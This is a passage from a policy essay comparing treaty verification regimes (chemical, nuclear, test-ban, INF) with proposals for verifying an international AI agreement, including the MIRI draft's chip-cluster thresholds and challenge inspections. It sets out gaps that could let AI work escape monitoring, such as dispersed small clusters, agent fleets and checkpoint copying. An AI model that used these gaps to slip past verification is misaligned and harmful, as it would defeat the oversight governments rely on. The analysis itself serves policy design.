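| Any other place the IAEA names | To take environmental samples there, such as soil, air or smears from surfaces | It must make the same effort, at adjacent locations or by other means |

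One clause lets the IAEA identify locations outside a site that it thinks could be "functionally related to the activities of that site". The state must then make every reasonable effort to describe what goes on at those locations and identify who does it, and the locations fall under the middle row of the table. For a research project spread over several buildings, this is the most useful wording in any of the treaties discussed here. An inspector could use it to ask why machines in one data centre exchange data every few minutes with machines in another.

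It would not by itself reach across the borders in the example. Each state has its own agreement with the IAEA, so B could describe and open only places under its own authority. Inspectors would have to ask C a matching question under C's agreement and compare the answers. D has accepted no such duty.

The Protocol's rules on declaring research leave another gap. A state must report the location of certain nuclear research "carried out anywhere", including abroad, if it funds, specifically authorises or controls the research, or if the work is done on its behalf. For other research, such as a private company's, the state need only make every reasonable effort to report work on a few sensitive subjects within its own territory. Under similar rules for AI, country A would not have to declare what its private lab does in country C unless A had specifically authorised the work, and C would have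 to make every reasonable effort to find out about it.

For these wider rights to apply, a state must also consent a second time, by bringing an Additional Protocol into force. According to the NPT Briefing Book, 144 states and Euratom, the European atomic energy community, had one in force at the end of 2025. Another 12 states, including Iran, had signed one but not brought it into force.

### Material that moves and files that multiply

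Nuclear material does travel, and safeguards allow for it. Operators divide their work into material balance areas, within which they can measure everything that enters, leaves or stays. Inspectors then look for a gap:

material unaccounted for = book inventory − physical inventory

A material balance area need not match a site. According to the IAEA's safeguards glossary, the agency may combine areas "at distinct sites" into one for its own accounts if that suits its verification needs. Inspectors can therefore count material together even when they have to enter separate sites to check it.

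Before exporting more than one effective kilogram of nuclear material, a state normally notifies the IAEA at least two weeks before the material is prepared for shipping. Inspectors can then measure and seal it. Responsibility passes to the importing state at an agreed point, no later than arrival, and a country the shipment only passes through does not become responsible. If the material will not be under IAEA safeguards at its destination, the exporting state must arrange for the importing state to confirm the transfer within three months.

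Much of this could work for AI chips. A chip can be in only one country at a time, and if B's records list 10,000 chips and inspectors count 9,000, they can ask about the missing 1,000. The same approach fails for checkpoints. If the lab copies a checkpoint from B to D, the original is still in B, so the physical inventory matches the books and the amount unaccounted for is zero. Responsibility can't pass from B to D on arrival, because both countries now have the model. The two weeks' notice would apply to a transfer that takes minutes, and D's government might never learn that a file had arrived.

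### A search area with no facility in it

The Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty of 1996 has to cover cases in which no facility is known. For example, seismometers may have recorded a tremor, and inspectors want to find out whether it was an explosion. According to an analysis published by the Federation of American Scientists, the inspection takes place where the event that triggered the request occurred. The area must be continuous and may not exceed 1,000 square kilometres, equivalent to a circle with a radius of about 18 kilometres.

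The boundary does not depend on who owns or operates a site or on what the state has declared, so a state cannot avoid an inspection by leaving a building off its list. Governments could use such a broad right to harass each other, and the treaty text published by the CTBTO (2023), the organisation set up to implement it, has a heading for frivolous or abusive requests. The treaty has not entered into force, so no inspector has yet used a search area under it.

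For AI, a search area could help a party that suspected B of hiding a data centre but knew only roughly where. Inspectors could look for substations, cooling equipment and fibre cables. The area could also cover a campus that its owner had split into buildings a few kilometres apart. But one continuous area of this size could not include distant data centres in both B and C, and a map could not show the connection between them.

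The larger difficulty is finding grounds to request an inspection. Instruments in other countries can detect and locate an underground explosion, but a forbidden training run gives off no comparable signal. Its power use may reveal a large data centre, which is often public knowledge anyway, and an experiment on eight chips would not stand out from the ordinary demand of an office block. A requesting government would need other evidence, such as a whistleblower's account or a provider's records, which would often name the building as well.

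### What carries over to the four countries

Here is what each approach would give inspectors in the example if an AI agreement copied it:

| Approach | A: headquarters | B: training chips | C: agents and logs | D: backup checkpoint |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chemical plant site | No site | One site | A separate site | No right of access |
| Challenge perimeter | Could enclose the offices | Could enclose the data centre | Could enclose the data centre | No right of access |
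| Nuclear site | No site, though inspectors might ask about the offices | One site, drawn by B | A separate site, drawn by C | No right of access |
| Test ban search area | No event to locate | Useful only for a hidden data centre | Useful only for a hidden data centre | No right of access |

Earlier treaties mostly treat buildings as connected because they are close together, and none groups a project's separate locations into one site. Distance is a poor guide in AI research, since neighbours may be rivals, as at Abilene, and one training run can span distant data centres.

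Declared boundaries work much better. A lab can move a training job in minutes, but it can't move a substation or a hall full of cooling equipment, so governments could agree on maps of the large data centres years before any dispute. This is useful because, under the challenge procedure, the inspected state has little to contest when the requested line falls inside a declared boundary.

Shared infrastructure is also a sound basis for a boundary. In a data centre, it includes power meters and network switches, whose readings a tenant would find harder to falsify than its own logs. The control plane is a difficult case because it may run in another country. It is surely an essential service, since no cloud data centre could serve its customers for long without it. But the nuclear guidelines count computing services only when they are adjacent, and drafters who copied that condition would exclude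 a control plane run from elsewhere.

A negotiated perimeter would also work, as long as the talks did not give the lab time to delete or export the evidence. It is worth keeping the rule that the inspected state may enlarge the requested area but not shrink it. Data would need a similar rule, so that a state could not let inspectors into the building while withholding the logs stored there.

### Does "operational control" mean the provider or the tenant?

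The Convention's criterion of "one operational control" suited chemical plants because the organisation that ran a plant normally also decided what it made. In the data centre in B, the provider runs the facility but the tenant decides what to compute, so normally only the tenant would start a forbidden experiment, although either could stop one.

The plant-site definition fits a cloud provider better than its tenant, because the provider runs the shared infrastructure that the definition lists, such as utilities, repair shops and administrative offices. The Euratom regulation also supports this reading, because it defines an operator as whoever is "legally responsible for setting up or operating an installation". The site in B would then be the provider's data centre, including the halls that other customers use. This boundary is stable and easy to find, but it includes many businesses that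 have nothing to do with the inspection, and the staff on site cannot explain the research.

The argument for defining the site by the tenant is that inspectors want to know what someone made. The Convention defines a unit by the chemical process that its equipment serves, and in a data centre the tenant chooses the process. But a site that consisted of the tenant's machines would change whenever the lab rented more chips or moved a job. The tenant's control also extends to C and D, so the whole project would be under "one operational control", but the "local integration" criterion would split it up.

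It is better to draw the boundary around the cloud provider, because inspectors need a boundary that will still be there when they arrive. But the provider is not the right party to account for the research. A chemical inspector can usually ask the same plant manager about both the site and the work done there, whereas an AI agreement that used the Convention's phrase unchanged would leave inspectors with no one to ask about one of them.

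Even the provider can be hard to identify. Anthropic leases data centres from Fluidstack to house Google's chips. Each of the three companies could argue that one of the others had "operational control" of these sites, so drafters would have to specify which functions the term covers.

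## What should an AI agreement treat as the site?

Drafters of an AI agreement could base a site's boundary on either the provider or the tenant. The four main options are the building, the connected cluster of chips, the tenant's cloud account, and the company together with its affiliates.

| Candidate | What inspectors could enter or examine | What they would miss | Who could redraw the boundary |
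|---|---|---|---|
| Building | Data halls, power meters, network rooms and any records on the premises | The purpose of the work, and everything the project keeps elsewhere | The provider, by building, selling or subdividing, usually over months |
| Connected cluster | The chips that work together and the links between them | Ordinary servers, stored checkpoints and the people in charge | Whoever controls the network, sometimes within minutes |
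| Cloud account | The tenant's machines, files, logs and bills in every region | Work under other accounts, with other providers or on the lab's own machines | The tenant, within minutes |
| Company and affiliates | Offices, contracts, staff and all the company's accounts | Work by contractors, unaffiliated firms and government bodies | The company's owners, by restructuring, over days or weeks |

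### Four possible boundaries

The building is the most stable of the four options, but Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, recommend tracking AI chips rather than data centres. A government that wanted to cheat could split a training run that needs 100,000 H100s across 20 data centres with 5,000 chips each, and could afford to do so even if the split made the run 30 per cent more expensive. Each data centre would draw about six megawatts, as much as 5,500 American homes. By one estimate, around 500 data centres worldwide already had more than 10 megawatts of capacity. Inspecting every data centre of that size would take inspectors to many buildings with no AI chips, including some that run governments' classified networks.

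This argument assumes that a state is hiding its chips. A commercial lab that rents openly is easier to find, and Scher and Thiergart accept that focusing on data centres may be enough where nobody is trying very hard to evade the rules. For international agreements, they would monitor both chips and data centres.

A connected cluster is a set of chips that can work on one job. It may fill a single rack or, with a fast enough network, several buildings. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) counts chips in many locations as one cluster if a single entity controls them. On that definition, the chips in B and C could be one site, which none of the older treaties would allow. The site would still exclude the ordinary servers where agents write and test code, and the storage system in D, because neither contains AI chips. The term "controls" also raises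 the same problem as "operational control".

The cloud account matches the research most closely. With access to the lab's account, inspectors could see the chips in B, the agents' logs in C and the checkpoint in D without seeing other customers' work. But an account is only an entry in a provider's records, so the lab could open another in minutes, or have a subsidiary or reseller open it. A lab that uses several providers already has several accounts. None of the proposals compared here uses the account as its main unit. Baker and colleagues come closest, because they would require organisations to declare both the large clusters they own and those they use. A provider and its tenant would then both have to declare the same machines.

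If the site is the company, inspectors can go to its offices in A, ask for every contract and account, whichever provider is involved, and could even stay there. In *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) propose placing American and Chinese auditors inside selected high-risk organisations, such as former AI labs. Scher has since listed 28 ways to verify restrictions on research, although some are not ready to use and others may prove undesirable. Two of them, search warrants and reviews of training code, fit a company better than a set of chips. In *A Model for Governing the AI Frontier (Part II)*, Martin and Kelly (2026) argue that governments can constrain AI development in ways that outsiders can audit.

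The company boundary is weak because it relies on the word "affiliate", which would not cover an independent firm to which a lab handed forbidden work. A secret government project might involve no company at all. Even an honest lab's project would extend beyond the boundary. For example, inspectors with a right to enter Anthropic and its affiliates could visit its offices but probably not the data centres it leases from Fluidstack, a separate company.

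### The covered chip cluster

Of these proposals, only the one by Scher and colleagues is a draft treaty, with fifteen articles and a commentary. They work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which expects a catastrophe if anyone uses present methods to build artificial superintelligence, meaning AI substantially smarter than humans at all cognitive tasks. Under the draft, the United States and China would lead a coalition to prevent such a catastrophe. Scher and colleagues present the draft as an illustration, call its numbers best guesses and acknowledge that the political will for it does not exist.

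The draft's basic unit is the covered chip cluster, which is any set of AI chips or networked cluster with more than 16 H100-equivalents of capacity. Chips form a networked cluster if they meet any one of three tests:

- **Co-location:** they are physically in the same place.
- **Bandwidth:** the connections between the separate machines that hold them add up to more than 25 gigabits per second.
- **Shared work:** they are "networked to perform workloads together".

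Three standard eight-chip servers in one building would qualify, and so would every supercomputer. Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025, and MIRI's *Summary* of the draft compares a cluster of that size to one a well-funded university lab might have. The drafters chose 25 gigabits per second because internet connections outside data centres are slower, so ordinary people would not break the rule by accident.

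The number 16 follows from the draft's limits on the number of arithmetic operations in a training run. A lab must report any run above 10²² operations in advance, and both American and Chinese inspectors must approve it. The draft forbids runs above 10²⁴. A small cluster can go unmonitored if it is too slow to reach the upper limit in a useful time.

An H100 can perform 990 trillion operations per second at 16-bit precision, and about twice as many at 8-bit precision. The drafters assume that a lab would use 8-bit precision and get half the maximum speed out of its chips, so the two adjustments cancel out:

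16 × (990 × 10¹²) × 2 × 0.5 = 1.584 × 10¹⁶ operations per second

10²² ÷ (1.584 × 10¹⁶) ≈ 631,000 seconds ≈ 7.3 days

10²⁴ ÷ (1.584 × 10¹⁶) ≈ 63.1 million seconds ≈ 2 years

The same calculation gives the times for other clusters. The last column shows when the drafters expect governments to have clusters of each size under monitoring, counted from the day the agreement takes effect.

| H100s in the cluster | Time to 10²² operations | Time to 10²⁴ operations | Under monitoring by |
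|---|---|---|---|
| 100,000 | 1.7 minutes | 2.8 hours | Day 1 |
| 10,000 | 17 minutes | 1.2 days | Day 1 |
| 1,000 | 2.8 hours | 11.7 days | Day 10 |
| 100 | 1.2 days | 117 days | Day 100 |
| 16 | 7.3 days | 2 years | Year 2 |
| 1 | 117 days | 32 years | Never |

These times assume that each cluster works alone. A hundred 16-chip sites that trained one model together, with no loss of efficiency, would reach 10²⁴ operations in 7.3 days. The draft's shared-work test would treat the hundred sites as one covered cluster, and a separate article restricts research into distributed training that could evade monitoring. But the research restriction comes late, because Google has already published Decoupled DiLoCo.

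The threshold would also become too high if training methods kept improving. The draft cites an estimate that the computing needed to reach a given level of ability falls by a factor of three each year. At that rate, 16 chips could do in two years what takes 144 today. The drafters' main answer is to ban research that makes training more efficient. They also expect the threshold may have to fall, perhaps to eight chips.

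The draft's technical body can propose a new threshold, subject to a veto by either the United States or China. In urgent cases its director-general can impose one immediately, for up to 30 days. Chip owners can also affect the boundary. They must give 14 days' notice before moving chips, but they could reconnect them in minutes by changing network settings. Governments must list the connections in a register but need to update it only every 90 days, so a cluster could grow or split several times between updates.

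### Bringing the chips to the inspectors

To reverse dispersal, Article V of the draft gives each country 120 days to find all its covered clusters, move them into declared facilities and register the chips' location, type, number and, where available, serial numbers. If there are still too many facilities to monitor, the technical body can tell the country to consolidate further. Inspectors must be able to reach the facilities, and the draft suggests a limit of 12 hours from an airport with scheduled international flights.

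Large data centres could stay where they are, under private ownership, with monitoring added. Clusters of fewer than 1,000 chips would mostly have to move into bigger facilities, where their owners could keep using them remotely. The drafters don't think this would be very burdensome, because cloud customers already work this way. But many chip owners would become tenants in someone else's facility, so in even more projects one party would run the building while another directed the work.

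The twelve-hour travel limit gives an operator little time to empty a data hall, but ample time to copy a checkpoint abroad. To prevent such copying, the draft relies on continuous verification rather than the inspectors' arrival. Article VII requires this verification inside each facility, and it may include resident inspectors, tamper-proof cameras and measurements of power use and network traffic. If the technical body cannot verify what the chips are doing, the operator must switch them off. The travel limit therefore matters mainly for counting and examining hardware.

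Consolidation would be expensive. Countries might have to build more data centres to hold the chips, and the US government would owe compensation for any chips it seized. The drafters also concede the agreement would impose costs on industry and could lead to leaks of sensitive information. Consolidation might make leaks worse, because each building that foreign inspectors visited would hold more companies' secrets.

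The timetable is also doubtful. Article V allows 120 days for all covered clusters, but the draft's appendix allows two years to find the smallest ones. The drafters think data centres with 10,000 chips are probably easy to find, are unsure about those with 1,000, and expect serious difficulty below 100. They also estimate that smugglers have brought between 100,000 and one million H100s into China. That many would fill between 6,250 and 62,500 sites of 16 chips each.

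Some governments would object to consolidating chips. The drafters favour concentration partly because other countries could disable the chips more easily if their owner broke the agreement, but a host state might refuse for the same reason. Emirati officials are reportedly spreading out their planned data centres because of the Iranian attacks. *Verification for International AI Governance*, by Harack, Trager and colleagues, proposes research into an arrangement that might suit such a government better. Inspectors would check data centres housed in containers, then monitor them after the owner had moved them to undisclosed locations. Each site would still have a precise boundary, but inspectors would have to trust the monitoring equipment because they wouldn't know where to make unannounced visits.

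### A fleet of agents on many small sites

Suppose the lab in the four-country example rents 100 small offices across B and C and puts 16 H100s in each. The offices all run research agents that use the same model and share a store of code and results. The 1,600 chips would cost about $50 million at 2025 prices. No office counts as a covered cluster, which must have more than 16 H100-equivalents.

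The co-location test therefore misses the fleet. It would work better if the lab had rented the same chips in large cloud data centres, because those buildings would already count as covered clusters. Even then, the register would list the chips in each building but would not show that 1,600 of them, spread across different buildings, belonged to one project.

The bandwidth test probably misses it too, because agents mostly exchange text. An agent that writes 100 tokens (short pieces of text) per second produces roughly 3.2 kilobits per second. Ten thousand of them would produce 32 megabits per second, and the lab would need almost eight million to reach 25 gigabits per second. If the drafters meant the capacity of the connections rather than the traffic on them, a hundred one-gigabit office lines would be well over the limit, at 100 gigabits per second. But on that reading the test would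 also combine the chips of any hundred unrelated businesses with similar internet connections.

Only the shared-work test clearly fits. To apply it, inspectors would have to prove that the agents shared a task queue, a results store or a research goal. The lab could reply that each agent was doing a separate job, like thousands of customers using the same chatbot at once. The draft does not define "workload", so the lab would have an arguable case.

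Proof that these offices formed a cluster would have to come from the lab's logs, the control plane, bills or a witness. The draft gives inspectors a standing right to examine declared facilities, but the offices would be undeclared until someone had that proof. Inspectors would need the evidence before they had the access that could produce it, and routine monitoring would be unlikely to find the fleet. A whistleblower could supply that evidence, and the draft would protect whistleblowers and offer them asylum. It also allows challenge inspections of suspected sites.

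Network monitoring could supply some of the proof at declared sites. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (2026) proposes recording traffic between a data centre's clusters and the outside world instead of monitoring each chip. If B and C both had this recording equipment, inspectors could compare the records to look for regular exchanges between the two. The method does not address undeclared computing, so it would not help with the offices.

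Each office in the fleet could complete a training run of 10²² operations in 7.3 days, and no one has to report runs up to that size. A hundred offices could finish 5,000 such runs in a year if they did nothing else. According to the estimate Scher cites, many useful experiments are smaller still. The draft's training limits would permit all of these experiments, so only its ban on certain kinds of research could make them illegal.

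The agents' own work is inference. Scher and colleagues acknowledge that it is much easier to check whether someone is creating a new AI system than to check that an existing one is not doing dangerous work, such as research towards superintelligence. In August 2025 they did not think existing systems were obviously capable enough for this to matter much. The 1,200 lab employees who called for ways to pace automated AI research in July 2026 evidently thought it had started to matter.

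Scher and Thiergart suggest giving a group of, say, 128 chips fast connections to one another but a very slow connection to everything else. The group could then answer users' questions but not join a large training run efficiently. This is one of the most practical ways to monitor training, but it would not restrain research agents, which need little more outside bandwidth than a chatbot does.

A more promising approach is to control the model that the agents use. Scher and Thiergart would keep its parameters in a few highly secure, closely monitored data centres. Baker and colleagues suggest that a developer might encrypt every copy so that only chips with verification features could decrypt it. Inspectors could then concentrate on the places where the model could run. But developers have already released many capable models for anyone to download, and nobody can recall those copies. Scher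 and Thiergart also warn that protecting a model against the most capable states could take many years.

### How small a site should count?

The draft's threshold is far lower than most verification researchers would set. Baker and colleagues designed their system for projects that use thousands of high-end chips for several months. They suggest that a limit in the hundreds of thousands of chips may be more practical. Under either limit, the 1,600-chip fleet would probably be free to operate.

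Baker and colleagues give two reasons for leaving smaller projects out. Verification often relies on samples and approximate measurements, which can't easily separate a small violation from random error. Inspectors who looked for small projects would also intrude on more businesses, and eventually on people's own computers. They therefore see some benefit in a limit that restrains governments, though they accept that advanced AI may be dangerous even when used on a small scale.

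MIRI would answer that very few individuals own 16 H100s, so its rule would hardly touch private life. That is a fair reply for hobbyists, but it is weaker for universities and small companies, which would have to send their chips to someone else's building. It also doesn't address detection. Baker and colleagues point out that a cheat will look for the part of a system where discovery is least likely, so the whole system works roughly as well as its weakest part. With a limit of 16, that part is likely to be the search for small undeclared clusters.

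Harack and colleagues assume, pessimistically, that labs will be able to train large models across many data centres with little loss of efficiency. An agreement would then have to cover small data centres as well as large ones, so they propose a boundary that can vary in size. Inspectors could put a secure enclosure around a pod of several hundred chips, a containerised data centre or an entire building, and place monitoring equipment where data crosses the boundary. The equipment could check work on older chips without built-in verification features.

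This would let an agreement use one method for clusters of very different sizes, but inspectors would still have to find them. Harack and colleagues discuss a related worry, that a country could show inspectors one fully monitored system while secretly running another. They reply that data systems are physical, so a country could prove that its key buildings had no hidden connections. That would show that the monitored system was isolated, but it wouldn't rule out the lab having chips in an office across the border.

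Koopmanschap and Barten leave the size of the threshold open and consider only specialised AI chips. They leave it to later research whether people could use consumer graphics chips and ordinary processors to break an agreement. This is a significant omission for automated research, since agents do part of their work on ordinary servers.

No treaty inspectorate has used any of these designs. Harack and colleagues judge that countries could not verify rules on data-centre computing today but could after five years of serious effort. Baker and colleagues think interviews and whistleblower programmes could start sooner than new hardware, but they doubt that interviews or whistleblowers would reliably expose small deployments, which need only a few people. AI agents would presumably reduce the number of people needed even further.

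### When the work is split between countries

Defining a site by its chips doesn't settle which government is responsible for research done in several places, so the MIRI draft has a separate rule. Article VIII divides sensitive research into "Controlled" research, which each country must monitor, and "Banned" research, which each country must prevent within its jurisdiction. Countries must also not assist banned research, such as by funding, hosting or supervising it, or by providing controlled chips.

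The drafters wrote this list for cases in which a company in one jurisdiction hires someone in a second to operate chips in a third. Each state is responsible for the part within its own jurisdiction, and none can cite the other two as an excuse. The rule works equally well if a research agent replaces the employee, because it depends on what each state allows and not on who does the work.

In the four-country example, A would have to stop its lab from funding and supervising the project. B would have to stop the provider from hosting the training, and C would have to stop it from hosting the agents. D would have no duty, because it has not joined. The article refers to each country's "jurisdiction" rather than its territory. Since A has nationality jurisdiction over the lab, it would arguably have to prevent the lab's work in B and C too. This would close the gap that the nuclear rules leave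 for private research abroad.

The article does not make clear whether a country breaks the rule if it unknowingly hosts banned research. If unknowing hosting is a violation, B would be responsible for encrypted work that neither its government nor the provider could read. If it isn't, every host can claim ignorance and has an incentive not to look.

Baker and colleagues suggest a compromise between these two readings. Cloud providers and host governments can usually detect a violation sooner than international inspectors can, so an agreement could require them to report what they find. Failure to report might then indicate that they were complicit. This seems reasonable for large training runs, which providers can probably recognise. It would be much less fair for research agents, because a provider that cannot tell an agent from a chatbot may not know there is anything to report.

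Under Article VIII, inspectors would also enter the data centres in B and C as separate declared facilities, each listed in its own country's register. They would have to work out for themselves that the two belonged to the same project.

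## Whose consent is needed when the site is in another country?

Before inspectors could link the training in B to the agents in C, they would need each government's consent to search buildings, question staff or take records in its territory. The Permanent Court of International Justice stated in 1927, in a case about the French steamship *Lotus*, that a state may not exercise its power in another state's territory unless some rule permits it. Inspectors from an international body need the same consent.

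A government can consent to a single visit or, in advance, to a whole class of visits. Arms-control treaties rely on advance consent: each party promises to admit any inspection that meets the agreed conditions, so individual visits need no new consent. A government can still refuse entry, but it would be breaking the treaty, and other governments might suspect it of hiding something.

A treaty binds only the states that accept it, so two countries cannot agree between themselves to an inspection in a third. That country must also consent, either by joining the same treaty or by signing a separate agreement. The Chemical Weapons Convention relies on shared membership, while the 1987 missile treaty between the United States and the Soviet Union needed separate agreements with seven other countries.

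### The Host State in the Chemical Weapons Convention

The Convention uses "Host State" only for a country whose territory contains facilities or areas "of another State" that has joined the Convention, not for every country where a building stands. The Inspected State Party is normally the party on whose territory, or under whose jurisdiction or control, the inspection takes place. But if one party owns a site on another party's territory, the owner is the Inspected State Party.

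If the American army kept a chemical depot in Germany, the United States would be the inspected state and Germany the host state. Part II of the Verification Annex, on the US Chemical Weapons Convention Web Site, divides the work of an inspection between them.

Both countries must first have accepted the inspectors (paragraph 9). Each party receives a list of names and has 30 days to reject any of them in writing, and no reason is needed. Any inspector not rejected in that time counts as accepted. A party can also object later, but the objection takes effect after 30 days, and a state that has received notice of an inspection cannot have anyone removed from that team.

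The Convention's secretariat must notify both countries at the same time (paragraph 34). The notice identifies the site, the inspectors and their time of arrival, and the inspected state has one hour to acknowledge it.

Under paragraph 19, the United States "shall exercise the rights and fulfil the obligations" of the inspection, while Germany "shall facilitate" it. American officials could accompany the team, sit in on staff interviews and object to irrelevant questions. Germany would have to let the inspectors in immediately and support their work. The team should reach the site within 12 hours of arriving at the point of entry, with help from either government.

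This arrangement would suit a rented data centre well, because one country would give inspectors access and another would have to explain what is inside. But it covers only facilities that belong to a state, and most chemical plants and data centres belong to companies.

The ordinary rule applies to a foreign-owned private plant. The Convention makes each party open the relevant facilities on its own territory to inspection, whoever owns them. If a German company owns a plant in Texas, the United States is the inspected state. Germany has no right to receive notice, reject inspectors or send an escort. It must apply its criminal law to German citizens who break the Convention abroad, but it has no such duty for German companies.

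This is reasonable for a chemical plant, since the managers and records are usually in Texas too. But in the four-country example, it would make B answer for research that only the lab from A could explain, and A would have no part in the inspection.

Companies close to a government, such as G42 in the Emirates, would be harder to classify. If G42 built a data centre abroad, the Host State clauses contain no test for how much state control would make it a facility "of" the Emirates. An AI agreement that used the same phrase would need to include such a test.

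### How five countries admitted Soviet inspectors

The Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty required the United States and the Soviet Union to destroy all their ground-launched missiles with ranges between 500 and 5,500 kilometres. Many of the American missiles were in Western Europe. Richter's *Implementing the INF-Treaty* recounts that Moscow wanted a multilateral treaty that would also oblige West Germany to scrap its own Pershing IA missiles. Washington insisted on a bilateral treaty, so the countries where the missiles stood had no duties under it, although inspectors would have to visit those countries.

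The United States negotiated with its allies while it was still negotiating the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces Treaty with Moscow. It signed the treaty on 8 December 1987 and, three days later in Brussels, an agreement with Belgium, Italy, the Netherlands, the United Kingdom and West Germany. The White House's *Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces Treaty Message from the President of the United States* (1988) told the Senate that the allies' formal consent was the legal basis for America's promise to let Soviet inspectors into those countries.

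The *Agreement among the United States of America and the Kingdom of Belgium* (HMSO, 1991), usually known as the Basing Country Agreement, set the same terms for all five host countries. They agreed to allow Soviet inspections of American missile facilities on their territory and to help the United States carry out its duties there. They kept the authority to enforce their own laws and took on only the obligations they had expressly accepted.

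In return, the United States remained "fully responsible" to the Soviet Union for the sites. It also promised not to propose or accept any change to the inspection rules that directly affected the hosts unless they expressly agreed.

For a short-notice visit, the Soviet Union told the United States at least 16 hours before its team landed, and the United States immediately passed the flight plan and the inspectors' names to the host country. The host had 90 minutes to approve the flight plan. At the airport, American and host officials could jointly examine the team's equipment and impound anything unrelated to the inspection.

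The Soviet team had to name the base between four and 24 hours after landing. Once it did, the Americans had one hour to stop any missiles or launchers from leaving, and the host had to help get the team there within nine hours. The host chose the route. The inspection could last 24 hours, or up to 32 if the escorts agreed, and the host could ask the Americans for a briefing afterwards.

The hosts had little say over who came. They could object to a name on the Soviet list only within 15 days, and only if the person had a criminal record or if the host or the United States had expelled them before. The United States then had to block that person. Hosts could also ask for the removal of an inspector who broke the rules during a visit.

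The United States chose the escorts, but the host could nominate one or more of them. A British defence minister told Parliament in June 1988 that an American agency would coordinate the inspections and that British officials would escort the Soviet teams throughout their stay (Hansard, 1988). The work was a burden for the hosts, who needed staff on call around the clock. Richter notes that they set up new units in their armed forces and their defence and foreign ministries.

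### The notes with Moscow and the Soviet side's hosts

The Basing Country Agreement was between allies and did not include the Soviet Union, so each host also exchanged diplomatic notes with the Soviet government. According to the White House, the notes recorded the host's agreement to the inspections and said that the Soviet Union would follow the treaty's terms and respect the host's laws. This gave each host a direct promise from the country whose officials it was admitting. The notes did not change the obligations between the United States and the Soviet Union.

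The Soviet Union had missiles in East Germany and Czechoslovakia, so it made similar agreements of its own with both countries. The United States exchanged notes with East Germany on 23 December 1987 and with Czechoslovakia on 5 January 1988.

Richter gives the dates and missile numbers for most of the bases:

| Base | Missiles in November 1987 | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Wüschheim, West Germany | 62 cruise missiles | First inspected on 4 July 1988; closed in the second half of 1990 |
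| Schwäbisch Gmünd, West Germany | Part of a force of 120 Pershing II missiles at three bases | First inspected on 4 July 1988; closed between December 1990 and May 1991 |
| Woensdrecht, Netherlands | None had arrived | Inspected in summer 1988 |
| Molesworth, United Kingdom | 18 cruise missiles | Closing inspection on 19 January 1989 |
| Florennes, Belgium | 20 cruise missiles | Missiles gone by 13 December 1988; closing inspection on 10 March 1989 |
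| Comiso, Italy | 108 cruise missiles | Still active in the treaty's second year |
| Greenham Common, United Kingdom | 101 cruise missiles | Closed between December 1990 and May 1991 |
| Hranice, Czechoslovakia | 39 Soviet SS-12 missiles | Missiles gone by March 1988; American inspection in July, with Czechoslovak escorts |

By the end of May 1991, when the last missiles were gone, American teams had carried out more than 400 inspections and Soviet teams 230. These totals include inspections in the two superpowers' own territory. Short-notice inspections continued until 2001. Each side could make 20 a year for the first three years, 15 for the next five and 10 for the last five, or 185 in all. According to Hansard, no more than half of a side's allowance could be used in any one country, so a single host would receive at most ten a year.

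Germany counted 74 inspections at 12 sites between 1989 and 1998. After unification, it had former American and former Soviet bases on its territory and had to escort both sides' inspectors.

The arrangements seem to have worked well. Richter found no major problems with the short-notice visits. The most serious dispute in his account, over an American X-ray scanner in March 1989, was at the Votkinsk missile plant in the Soviet Union, so it did not involve a host country's consent.

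This is good evidence that a country can admit inspectors under a treaty it has not joined. But conditions were easier than they would be for AI. The missiles belonged to the American government, which could order its soldiers to open the doors. The two sides had exchanged lists of every site, and inspectors visited only 31 American sites at the start. The host countries were also allies that supported the treaty. A country that has spent years attracting a data centre might be much less willing to accept inspections that could lead to its closure.

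### Challenge inspections in the draft AI agreement

Article X of the draft treaty by Scher and colleagues would let any party request a challenge inspection if there is credible information about dangerous AI activities, but the Executive Council would have to approve it by consensus. At first, the Council's only members would be the United States and China.

If the Council approves, the country where the site is has 24 hours to grant access. In the meantime, officials from a party may watch the site and inspect people and vehicles that leave. This goes further than the Chemical Weapons Convention, which does not let inspectors search people at the exits. The state under inspection and the state that requested it must both approve the team. A party's territory can receive at most 20 challenge inspections a year.

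The draft's Article X is modelled on the Chemical Weapons Convention but reverses its voting rule. Under the Convention, a challenge inspection goes ahead unless three-quarters of a 41-member council vote within 12 hours to stop it. Under the draft, either the United States or China could block an inspection alone, even of a site on its own soil, but no other party could.

| | Chemical Weapons Convention, state facility abroad | Basing Country Agreement | Draft AI agreement |
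|---|---|---|---|
| Who answers for the site | The state that owns the facility | The United States | Not defined, but probably the host |
| Who can stop a challenge or short-notice visit | Three-quarters of the council | No one, within the annual limit | The United States or China |
| Host's say over inspectors | Can reject names in advance for any reason | Can object to criminals and people previously expelled | Must approve the team, if it counts as the inspected state |
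| Time limit | 12 hours from the point of entry to the site | 9 hours from the naming of the site | 24 hours from the Council's call |

The limit of 20 may also be too low for small sites. Suppose the lab in the earlier example had put half of its 100 small offices in B and half in C. If each office counted as a separate site, inspectors could not visit them all until the third year. The draft does not specify whether one challenge inspection can cover several addresses.

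### What has a host without a seat agreed to?

If B joins this agreement, it consents in advance to any challenge inspection that Washington and Beijing approve, up to the yearly limit. It is legally normal for a state to accept the decisions of a body on which it has no seat, as most United Nations members do with the Security Council. But members of the Chemical Weapons Convention's council serve two-year terms, so other countries get a turn. The AI draft lets its Council invite other parties to join a debate and see sensitive information, but not vote.

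B would have some control over which inspectors came, provided it counted as the inspected state. The technical body would keep lists of approved inspectors, which suggests that B would normally approve people in advance. But Article X does not stop a state from withdrawing its approval after the Council has called an inspection. A government could therefore delay by rejecting one team after another while the 24 hours ran out. Drafters could fix this by copying the Chemical Weapons Convention's ban on late objections almost word for word.

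B's larger problem is that the terms could change after it joins. The Council can change the limit of 20 inspections a year by consensus. It can also amend the agreement itself, and an amendment takes effect once the Council's own members agree. B might accept 20 inspections a year and later have to admit 100. The countries that hosted American missiles had a written guarantee against such changes.

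The draft also gives B little control over information. Inspectors must pass only relevant findings to the Council, but the technical body must share everything it receives, unfiltered, with the United States and China. Article X gives B no right to a briefing like the one the missile hosts could request. If a data centre in B also served local banks and hospitals, B's government would want to know what the inspectors had seen.

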